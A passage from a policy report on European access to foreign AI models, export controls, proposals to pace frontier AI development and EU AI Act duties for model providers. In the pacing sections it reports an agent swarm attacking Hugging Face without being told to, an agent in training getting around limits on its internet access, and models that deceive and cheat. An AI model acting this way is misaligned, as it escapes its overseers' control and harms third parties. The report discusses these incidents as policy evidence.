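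The US government may not need a formal order to limit access. Later in June, OpenAI said that at the government's request it would first offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved, Ghaffary and Eastland reported.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials track goods by identifiers such as serial numbers. This is a good argument about software that people can copy, but a closed model stays on servers its developer controls, so the developer can cut off access, as Anthropic did worldwide in an evening.

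### When the supplier decides

Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight family released in April 2025, barred EU developers from using the models, though no government had ordered it. The licence's usage policy gave no rights in multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people living in the EU or companies based there, and every Llama 4 model was multimodal. Europeans could still use finished products that others had built on Llama 4. This put a German software firm at a disadvantage against an American competitor, which could build on Llama 4 and sell the product in Germany. Meta had said in 2024 that it would keep multimodal models out of the EU because European regulation was unpredictable.

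An open-weight model is a safe fallback only if its licence allows the use a firm has in mind. Anyone in Europe could find the Llama 4 files online, but a European bank or hospital can hardly run its business on a model it has no licence to use. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use and excludes no region.

Customers can also lose a model because of who owns the product they use. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, a programming tool, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. SpaceX develops Grok, which competes with OpenAI's models. Cursor is American, so nationality was not the issue, but a European software company could face the same problem if a rival of its model supplier bought it. Cursor had about eleven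 weeks' notice, long enough to test a replacement and move customers to it, whereas Fable 5's users had a few hours at most.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says that the owner of a closed model can raise its price or retire a version, and the user can do nothing about it. In a column in Le Monde, he predicted that Europe would end up with second-tier "export versions", according to ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument because Mistral sells an alternative. His prediction has not come true for most products. Anthropic, for example, sells Fable 5 to both Europeans and Americans. The prediction is more accurate for the strongest cyber models.

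### Cyber models for selected users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its first Mythos model could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave a preview to 50 partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for cyber defence. The partners, which included technology companies, financial institutions and American government agencies, found more than 10,000 critical flaws, according to Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India*. European authorities were not in the first group. Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came too late, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

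In June Anthropic opened the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The countries the Financial Times named include seven of the EU's 27 members: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Anthropic also offered access to ENISA, which would be the first EU body to have it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

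ENISA did not start testing Mythos until September. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported the Commission's confirmation on 10 September. Anthropic was not solely responsible for the delay. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported in June that the European side still had to agree on a framework for secure use, and the American order came soon afterwards. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* noted that when ENISA began testing, it did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

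OpenAI has been more forthcoming. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already given ENISA a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and then GPT-6 Astra. ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026) reported that by October ENISA was also testing how well Mistral's models can find, repair and exploit weaknesses.

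A delay of a few months matters more in cybersecurity than in most fields. When a software company publishes a security patch, an attacker can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank warned that this work might take 30 minutes instead of weeks, according to Cybersecurity Italia's *Anthropic allarga l’accesso a Mythos anche all'Europa (e l’Italia)*. A bank that installs patches once a month would be exposed for most of that month.

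Giving ENISA access helps European officials judge the danger, but it does not give a power company outside Project Glasswing a tool to check its own systems. The company benefits when an American partner finds a flaw in widely used software, because the fix goes to everyone. It gets no such help with software that only it or a few other European firms use.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

A user who loses a closed model can switch to another supplier's closed model or to an open-weight one. If the American government cut off all the leading American models, the best open-weight models would be the main fallback. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, whose estimate covers only cyber tasks, puts the lag at four to seven months.

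Epoch also combines many tests into a Capabilities Index, on which the leading score has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a four-month lag is about 5 points. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. A user who moved from the best closed model to the best open-weight one would lose a little under a third of that 17-point gain.

The gap may be less tolerable than it sounds, because the 5 points are an average over many kinds of work. An open-weight model might be almost as good at summarising documents but much worse at long programming jobs. Developers can also train their models for public tests, which makes the gap look smaller than it is in use. The 12-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index uses a different scale, so it does not mean a lag of nearly ten months. A comparison with models on general sale also leaves out restricted ones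 such as Mythos 5, which matter most in cybersecurity.

The estimate also assumes that developers keep publishing new weights. If they stopped, and the frontier kept advancing at 15 points a year, a gap of 5 points would become 20 after a year.

So far the supply does not seem to be drying up. At least seven developers had strong open-weight models on offer in 2026:

- Xiaomi, with MiMo-V2.6-Pro;
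- Zhipu, with GLM-5.3;
- Moonshot, with Kimi K3;
- DeepSeek, with V4.1 Flash;
- Meta, with Muse Glimmer;
- Mistral, with a model nicknamed Le Chonk;
- Motif, with the model that it entered in South Korea's competition.

But three companies known for open weights held back the weights of important models. Meta kept Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4, closed in April. Alibaba did the same with Qwen4-Max in November, and Moonshot had not released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October. These cases don't clearly show a retreat from open weights, because Alibaba has long kept its Max models closed, Moonshot may have been late, and Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer.

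The more serious weakness is that the first four companies listed, which make the strongest of these models, are Chinese. A European firm that loses access to American models would often have to rely on what Chinese companies choose to publish and what their government allows.

The two sources of supply may also be connected. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has repeatedly accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distilling its models by training on their answers. If this has helped Chinese developers keep up, an American order strict enough to keep foreigners out would slow them down too. Open-weight models could then fall further behind just when Europeans needed them most.

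### Losing chips or cloud services

A downloaded model is useful only to someone with computers that can run it. SK Telecom's model in the Korean programme has 688 billion parameters, or 688 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia B200 chip has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need four chips. In practice a firm would use an eight-chip server, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. Most hospitals and small firms would rent one from a cloud company, usually American, so they would still depend on the United States.

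A European-built model would have the same problem, as the table shows.

| What Europe loses | Effect on an open-weight model it has downloaded | Effect on a model it has built |
|---|---|---|
| Rented American models | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| American cloud services | Works only on machines that others cannot switch off | Works only on machines that others cannot switch off |
| New American chips | Keeps working, but serves few extra users | Keeps working, but serves few extra users and is harder to replace with a better one |

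The US government has restricted foreign access to both cloud services and chips before. Its sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries, including 17 of the EU's 27 members. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal that May, two days before companies had to comply.

Losing cloud services is much less likely than losing one new model, because American companies earn a great deal from these services in Europe and thousands of firms and public bodies use them every day. But it would do far more damage, because no comparable service would be ready for all those users. The customers who lost Fable 5 went back to Opus 4.8.

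Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, responded to the June suspension by pointing to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. This makes sense if the aim is to keep services running, because the same chips can run an open-weight model or a British one. For most users, the best protection is a second supplier, an open-weight model they have already tested, and access to computers that a foreign company cannot switch off. Practice in switching, which is part of what Ward-Jackson and McBride call AI latency, costs little by comparison. As long as good open-weight models continue to be released, a European model would add security mainly for public bodies that cannot trust a Chinese model with their work.

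### Which uses can bear an interruption

Most office work can continue when access to a foreign model is suspended. For example, a bank that uses a rented model to draft loan assessments might save two hours on each one, or one hour with a weaker model that needs more checking. During a three-week suspension, an officer who handles four applications a week would spend 24 more hours on them with no model, or 12 more with the weaker one. Customers would wait longer, but the bank could still lend.

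A hospital's discharge letters are similar, because doctors can write them by hand for a while. But the hospital should choose a replacement model in advance, so that it can arrange to transfer patients' records and its doctors can learn what mistakes the new model tends to make. Factories are often even safer, because the small model that predicts when a pump will fail can run on the manufacturer's own computers, and a technician who loses the rented model can go back to reading the manual.

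Software companies that build a product around one model are in a weaker position. They must retest every feature with the replacement model, which may take weeks, while their customers complain. They could cope with an interruption if they had Cursor's eleven weeks of notice, but probably not if it began the same evening.

Even a brief loss of access to a model causes a failure in services that act without a person, such as an automated agent that reroutes deliveries overnight or answers a utility's emergency line. Such a service needs a second model from another supplier, already connected and tested, that takes over automatically. Where a failure could injure someone, the operator should also have staff who can take over.

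Cyber defence is the hardest case, because the attacker may still have the better model. A European model at today's level would not close the gap. Defenders need early access to the strongest models, which they can get only by agreement or through legal powers. They also need systems that can contain an attack quickly. The Commission's IT department is preparing automatic countermeasures for some high-risk attacks, including those outside working hours, according to a document obtained by Politico and described by ECO.

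Law firms and financial traders have opponents too, so a suspension hurts them if those opponents keep the model. In June, American law firms and traders lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, but they would have kept it under an order that Anthropic could enforce by nationality.

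## The calls to slow frontier development, and whom a slowdown would serve

How much a region loses when it can't get the newest foreign models depends on how fast those models improve. In 2026 many of the people who build them asked for slower improvement. If they succeed, regions that are behind might catch up or stay behind for longer, depending on who slows down.

### Four kinds of request

Politicians and journalists use "pause", "slowdown" and "pacing" for proposals that would affect developers very differently.

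A halt would stop developers from making more capable models, or any models above a certain level. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for one in a 2025 open letter, which proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. More than 50,000 people had signed the letter when the Center for AI Safety reported on it.

In an essay published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mainly asks that developers keep improving their models, but more slowly.

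Under conditions for proceeding, a developer has to meet certain requirements before it releases a model or trains the next one, but a developer that meets them quickly need not slow down. Amodei proposed something of this kind in June, when he called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

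Rival companies could also agree to follow the same safety standards, such as rules for containing an AI agent during a test, and still race each other.

### The employees' letter

The two leading developers disagreed in June about who should set the pace of frontier development. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from the option to slow or temporarily pause development, and promised to help build the systems needed to do so. OpenAI had said a day earlier that democratic governments must set the rules, and that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

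On 28 July, employees of both companies signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at its publication, from staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists. About 90 more people signed later.

The signatories were concerned about automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately pace progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, both technical and political, according to Fortune (2026). One such tool might be a reliable way to check how much computing power a rival is using for training.

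The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they called for neither a stop nor a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the American blogger thezvi supported the request and read it as preparation for later coordination. The signatures are therefore better evidence of what insiders expect than of what they want developers to do today. Many people who work on automated research evidently think it could soon move too fast for their own companies to manage.

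### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

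He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of independent evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
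3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to hosting the evaluators. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that they will have desks, badges, company laptops and permission to publish what they find. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

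The companies need the government's help to make the agreement, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Amodei asked the US government either to grant an antitrust waiver, so that the companies could hold narrowly defined talks about safety, or to mediate between them.

The Anthropic co-founder does not want China to gain from a slowdown. He supports limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A slowdown on these terms would include measures to slow the nearest followers too.

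In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which builds better AI still. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei again rejected a halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

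### How rivals and governments replied

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call in a much weaker form. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could delay releasing new capabilities to the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

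Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. At a conference in Dublin in October, he said that incidents had been small only because today's systems are not very powerful, and that they could become serious within a year or a few years unless companies put in more work, Krone reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely.

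President Donald Trump refused to slow down, saying "Whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The American case against slowing is mostly about China. When Amodei called for mandatory testing, former White House adviser David Sacks said a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval, and that this would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which would not accept the same limits (Fortune, August 2026).

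The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, also criticized Amodei's essay, calling it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. His support for chip controls makes that reading understandable.

The American government has accepted some of the safety measures without agreeing to slow development. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary code that technology companies signed in September, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. The United States and China have also agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents.

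### Von der Leyen's speech and its follow-up

Von der Leyen took up the call on 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay, in her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament. She said the heads of the most advanced companies had told the EU it was time to slow down on "self-recursive models", and that if the developers were clear about this, Europe should be too. *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, described this as backing a pause, although in the remarks it quoted she called for slower development rather than a halt.

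Von der Leyen's main argument was that new models would make hacking possible on a scale Europeans had never imagined, and that adversaries would soon have them. She promised joint work with Canada, Britain and other partners on model testing, verification, early warning and security, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026).

In the same speech she said Europe does not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from her 2025 speech, in which she described European AI as essential to the region's future independence. But she also said Europe needs more computing power and some AI capabilities of its own, particularly for national security.

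Members of the European Parliament were divided. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), the sceptics noted that most leading developers are based outside Europe.

Her most specific promise was to invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to pace frontier development. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists the meeting among the speech's initiatives. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* that von der Leyen gave no date and named no guests. No public account of the meeting seems to have appeared by early December, so it may not have happened yet.

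The Commission has been more active in seeking information from developers. By the Dublin conference it had asked all the large ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about their safety measures. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, warned there that competition might be so fierce that companies neglect safety and spend too little time on testing. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent incidents.

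Brussels is also trying again to negotiate a global agreement on AI. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a Financial Times report that it hopes for more success after Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, but would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

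Smaller countries have their own proposals for monitoring developers. Finland and Norway have started an initiative for an international monitoring body, and Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers want the EU to support the Canadian proposal. A monitoring body would not slow anyone by itself, but it could provide what the employees' letter says is missing, because no government will accept a limit if it can't tell whether others are keeping to it.

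### What companies have paused

Some companies have stopped parts of their own work, usually after something went wrong. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

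Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. In mid-September Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September. It said an agent in training had got around limits on its internet access. The company then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools, until it was confident in new safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

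These pauses show that companies can stop expensive work at short notice, even while they compete. But each company acted alone and meant to resume once it had fixed a problem, so the pauses were more like conditions for continuing development than a slowdown in its pace. Companies also kept releasing new models. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, two months after Amodei's essay.

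### The argument for slowing together

The supporters' case depends on two claims: that developers need time, and that none of them can take it alone.

Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its earlier letter asking for one. Models then could not act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of deception would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models do deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them how these faults arise and how to prevent them. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

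The other claim describes a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two laboratories are equally advanced. If both slow down, each keeps its customers and gains time to find out why its agents break rules. If only one slows down, it loses customers to the other. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even if they would prefer to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found American developers converging on this view in July. An agreement would solve the problem if each laboratory could be sure that the other was keeping to it, and embedded evaluators could provide that assurance.

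This is a strong case for coordination if the danger is real and close, but the slowdown most people have in mind may not be long enough. If a dangerous swarm is 6 to 12 months away at the present speed of development, halving that speed would delay it by only another 6 to 12 months. If it is one year away, developers would have to slow to a third of their present speed to delay it by two years.

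The time also has to produce safety research that still applies to later models. Amodei's comparison with bacteria weakens his case here, because if the next generation differs from today's models as much as today's differ from those of 2023, some of the lessons may not apply.

Some critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the two companies of racing irresponsibly towards self-improving superintelligence. Amodei argues that a careful company can lead the field and draw its rivals into a "race to the top" on safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that a leader who races also encourages everyone else to race, and that the standards at this "top" are still woefully inadequate.

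### The objections from Europe

European developers and researchers have raised objections of a different kind. They include Mistral; Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image models; Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email; and Clément Delangue, the French chief executive of Hugging Face.

Kristian Kersting, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Darmstadt, has alleged regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms obtain rules that protect them from competitors. The timing of the essay gives the charge some weight. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

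However, leaders of companies that are behind, including Musk and Hassabis, have also supported Amodei. They would lose if the current ranking became permanent, so their support is some evidence against simple self-interest. The evidence is not strong, because praising an essay commits them to nothing and no binding limit exists yet. A company can also profit from a rule that is needed anyway, so the better test is what each developer would have to give up under the rule.

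Embedded evaluators would probably not cost much. Suppose a company needs a team of ten at €300,000 each, or €3 million a year. For Mistral, which expects revenue of at least €1 billion, that is at most 0.3% of revenue. For Anthropic, whose revenue was more than a hundred times Mistral's by Grimm's comparison, it is less than 0.003%. Mistral could afford the team, but a start-up with revenue of €10 million would have to spend 30% of it. Amodei proposes the evaluators for frontier companies, and a rule that applied only to them would avoid this problem.

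Delangue supports embedded evaluators, although he criticizes the wider call. His company was the target of the July attack, so he has good reason to want independent people watching how developers test their agents. This is consistent with opposing a common limit on the pace of development.

The speed limit is the more serious threat to a company like Mistral. A developer that is behind can catch up only by improving faster than the leaders, and a common limit would forbid that. The answer is to apply the limit only above a certain level of capability, so that Mistral could keep improving at full speed for years. But it would meet the limit as soon as it became a real competitor, which might discourage investors from funding the attempt.

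Proton has different interests because it doesn't train frontier models. It launched its AI assistant in 2025 using open-weight models that others had made. Such companies benefit when developers keep publishing weights. Publication could continue during a slowdown, since the best open-weight models are some way behind the frontier, but strict conditions for release might prevent it, because nobody can withdraw a published model if a fault appears later.

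Karpf objects that the industry should not police itself, however sincere Amodei may be. Amodei answers that laws take time and AI is moving quickly, so companies should start on standards voluntarily while governments legislate. He also wants governments to require embedded evaluators at the other frontier companies. This partly meets Karpf's objection, but until a law exists, the companies can choose their own evaluators and end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

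### Who would catch up

Whether a slowdown would help regions that are behind depends on who slows down. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose that a follower is 5 points behind the leader on a capability index and that both gain 15 points a year. These are roughly the figures for the best open-weight models on Epoch AI's index. The follower would need four months to reach the leader's present level.

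| Case | Leader's gain per year | Follower's gain per year | What happens to the gap | Time for the follower to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows | 15 points | 15 points | Stays at 5 points | 4 months |
| Only the leader halves its rate | 7.5 | 15 | Closes in 8 months | 4 months |
| Both halve their rates | 7.5 | 7.5 | Stays at 5 points | 8 months |
| The leader halves its rate, and a third of the follower's progress comes from the leader | 7.5 | 12.5 | Closes in 12 months | About 5 months |
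| The leader halves its rate, and all of the follower's progress comes from the leader | 7.5 | 7.5 | Stays at 5 points | 8 months |

If only the leader slows, the follower gains 7.5 points on it each year and catches up after eight months. If both slow, the follower stays behind by the same number of points, and its lag in time doubles.

The last two rows account for what followers learn from leaders. Followers copy published methods, study how a new model behaves and sometimes train on its answers. When the leader produces less to learn from, this part of the follower's progress slows too. If a third of the follower's progress comes from the leader, the gap takes 12 months to close instead of eight. If half does, it takes 16 months.

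Nobody has measured this share well. It is probably large for a company that distils American models and smaller for one that does much original research. Tighter action against distillation, which Amodei also wants, would slow the company that distils even if the leader did not slow down.

European developers seem to be much further behind than 5 points, judging by the Korean ministry's comparison. Suppose a European developer is 30 points behind, which is two years of progress at the present rate. If only the leader halved its rate, the European developer would need four years to catch up, and it would have to keep improving by 15 points a year with far less revenue than the leader has.

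Withholding models, as Musk suggested, would have a different effect. Suppose the leader released nothing for six months but continued its research. The follower would gain 7.5 points, ending up 2.5 points ahead of the leader's best model on sale but still 5 points behind its unreleased one. The follower might win some customers during those months, then lose them when the leader released its new model.

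Short pauses hardly narrow the gap on this scale. If OpenAI had stopped all progress for the two weeks of its August pause, a follower gaining 15 points a year would have come about 0.6 points closer. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so the real effect was probably smaller.

### Which case each proposal resembles

The employees' letter would not change any developer's speed for now. If governments later used the tools to control the pace of all frontier development, the frontier developers would slow together, as in the case where both halve their rates. A developer two years behind might not be covered at first.

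Having only embedded evaluators is close to having no slowdown. The evaluators might delay a model by a few weeks when they find a fault, but they don't limit how much better the next model may be.

Coordination between companies in democratic countries is harder to classify, because there are two groups of followers. Chinese developers could continue at full speed, which resembles the case where only the leader slows. They are about four months behind the Americans and might catch up within a year. This is why Sacks's objection can't be dismissed, and why Amodei combines his proposal with chip controls. Mistral's position would depend on whether the companies counted it as a frontier developer. If they did, it would have to slow along with rivals that were far ahead of it.

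Global coordination would slow everyone, so it would preserve the present order in points but double the followers' lag in time. A complete halt would also preserve the present order. A ban on models above a fixed level would let followers catch up if they could continue up to that level. The leader would have to stop at the limit, and a follower two years behind would reach it two years later.

The speed limit on recursive self-improvement is the proposal most likely to help followers. It would affect the leaders, whose AI already does much of their research. It would also weaken the most urgent reason to build now, which is that a lead may grow by itself. However, a follower with fewer people may need automated research to catch up, and it would later reach the same limit.

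Von der Leyen seems to hope that only the leading companies will slow down, while Europe adds computing power, supports its start-ups and spreads AI through its industries. But she offered to support the industry's own efforts, and the leading companies are unlikely to design a slowdown in which they lose their lead. Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy should give them time without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead.

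### What this means for a region deciding whether to build

A slower frontier would make it cheaper to keep competing, even if everyone slowed. If frontier development moved at half the speed, a publicly funded model would take twice as long to go out of date, so a government could pay for a new one half as often. That would help a programme on the Korean scale.

A slowdown would make a regional frontier programme competitive with the leaders only if they slowed for several years while the region did not. The American government opposes this version of a slowdown more firmly than any other. A region that started a frontier programme expecting a slowdown would risk a great deal of money on a decision made in Washington and Beijing. It would be safer to plan for frontier development to continue at its present speed.

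A slowdown would delay better tools for a region that mostly uses foreign models. The delay would probably do only modest harm in most industries, because many firms have hardly begun to use the models already on sale. A hospital that is still connecting its records to last year's model loses little if next year's arrives six months late. People would lose more if they were waiting for a new medicine that only a much more capable model could help to find.

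Such a region should pay closer attention to what developers release than to how fast they improve. If developers slowed their research but kept selling and publishing models as before, the region's fallback would stay about as close to the best models as it is now. If they continued at full speed but kept the results to themselves or a few partners, the region's firms could fall further behind without any public ranking showing it. For cyber defence that would be the worst outcome, because a European power company might face attackers with access to a model it had never been able to test.

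## What the EU AI Act requires of general-purpose model providers

Most of the promises AI companies made in 2026 about pacing and outside evaluators are voluntary, so the companies can withdraw them. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts binding duties on the same companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish some information about its training data, and most must also document the model. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report incidents and guard the models against theft.

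### Which models and companies the Act covers

Article 3(63), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition applies however the model is released, whether as downloadable weights or through paid access. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

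Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission added a rule of thumb. Its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. Models that turn text into images or video also qualify, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). A thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could reach 10^23 FLOP in about 28 hours, so the threshold covers many models far below the frontier. The threshold is only an indication, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute its training took.

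The rule of thumb comes from Guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*).

A provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. Article 2, in the copy held by ETO AGORA, applies the Act to providers outside the EU if they place models on the EU market. Article 54 requires them to first appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the documentation and deals with the authorities. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, some internal uses also count as placing a model on the market, such as running it in a process essential to a service the company sells.

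If another company builds the model into a product, the developer keeps the duties for the model and the product's maker takes on those for the finished system, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the Guidelines treat the company that brings the model into the EU inside its product as the model's provider. A small European software firm could therefore acquire duties for a model it did not train and knows little about.

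### The duties of every provider

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists four duties. A provider must:

- write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests showed, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
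- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

The technical documentation includes the model's architecture, its training compute and its energy use. The public does not see it, and the authorities must keep it confidential.

The information for other companies is less detailed but more widely useful. For example, a software firm that wants to sell hospitals a tool for drafting discharge letters needs to know which languages the model handles well, how much text it can take in at once, and what its developer advises against using it for. Otherwise, the firm would have to discover the model's limits by trial and error, possibly on real patients' letters.

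The copyright duty builds on a 2019 EU directive, which lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has reserved that right. A newspaper, for example, can reserve it with a machine-readable notice on its website. The provider's policy must ensure that the provider finds and obeys such notices.

The summary of training content is the only one of the four that the provider must publish. Providers use a template to list the main collections of data and the internet domains that supplied the most material. A novelist can learn from the summary that a provider trained on a particular collection of books, but probably not whether the collection included her novel.

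Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets people obtain, use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. Open-weight models do not automatically qualify. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, barred European developers from using the models, so Llama 4 would be unlikely to qualify. The exemption also ends when a model is classified as posing systemic risk.

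| Duty | Ordinary model, closed | Ordinary model, open-source | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

### The systemic-risk class

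The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most powerful general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. For example, a model that helps thousands of criminals break into computers fits this description, unlike a chatbot that gives one customer bad advice.

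Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

The threshold works through the following procedure, from the European Commission's *Article 52*:

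1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it.
2. With the notification, it may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the class.
4. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the class and keeps it up to date, leaving out trade secrets.

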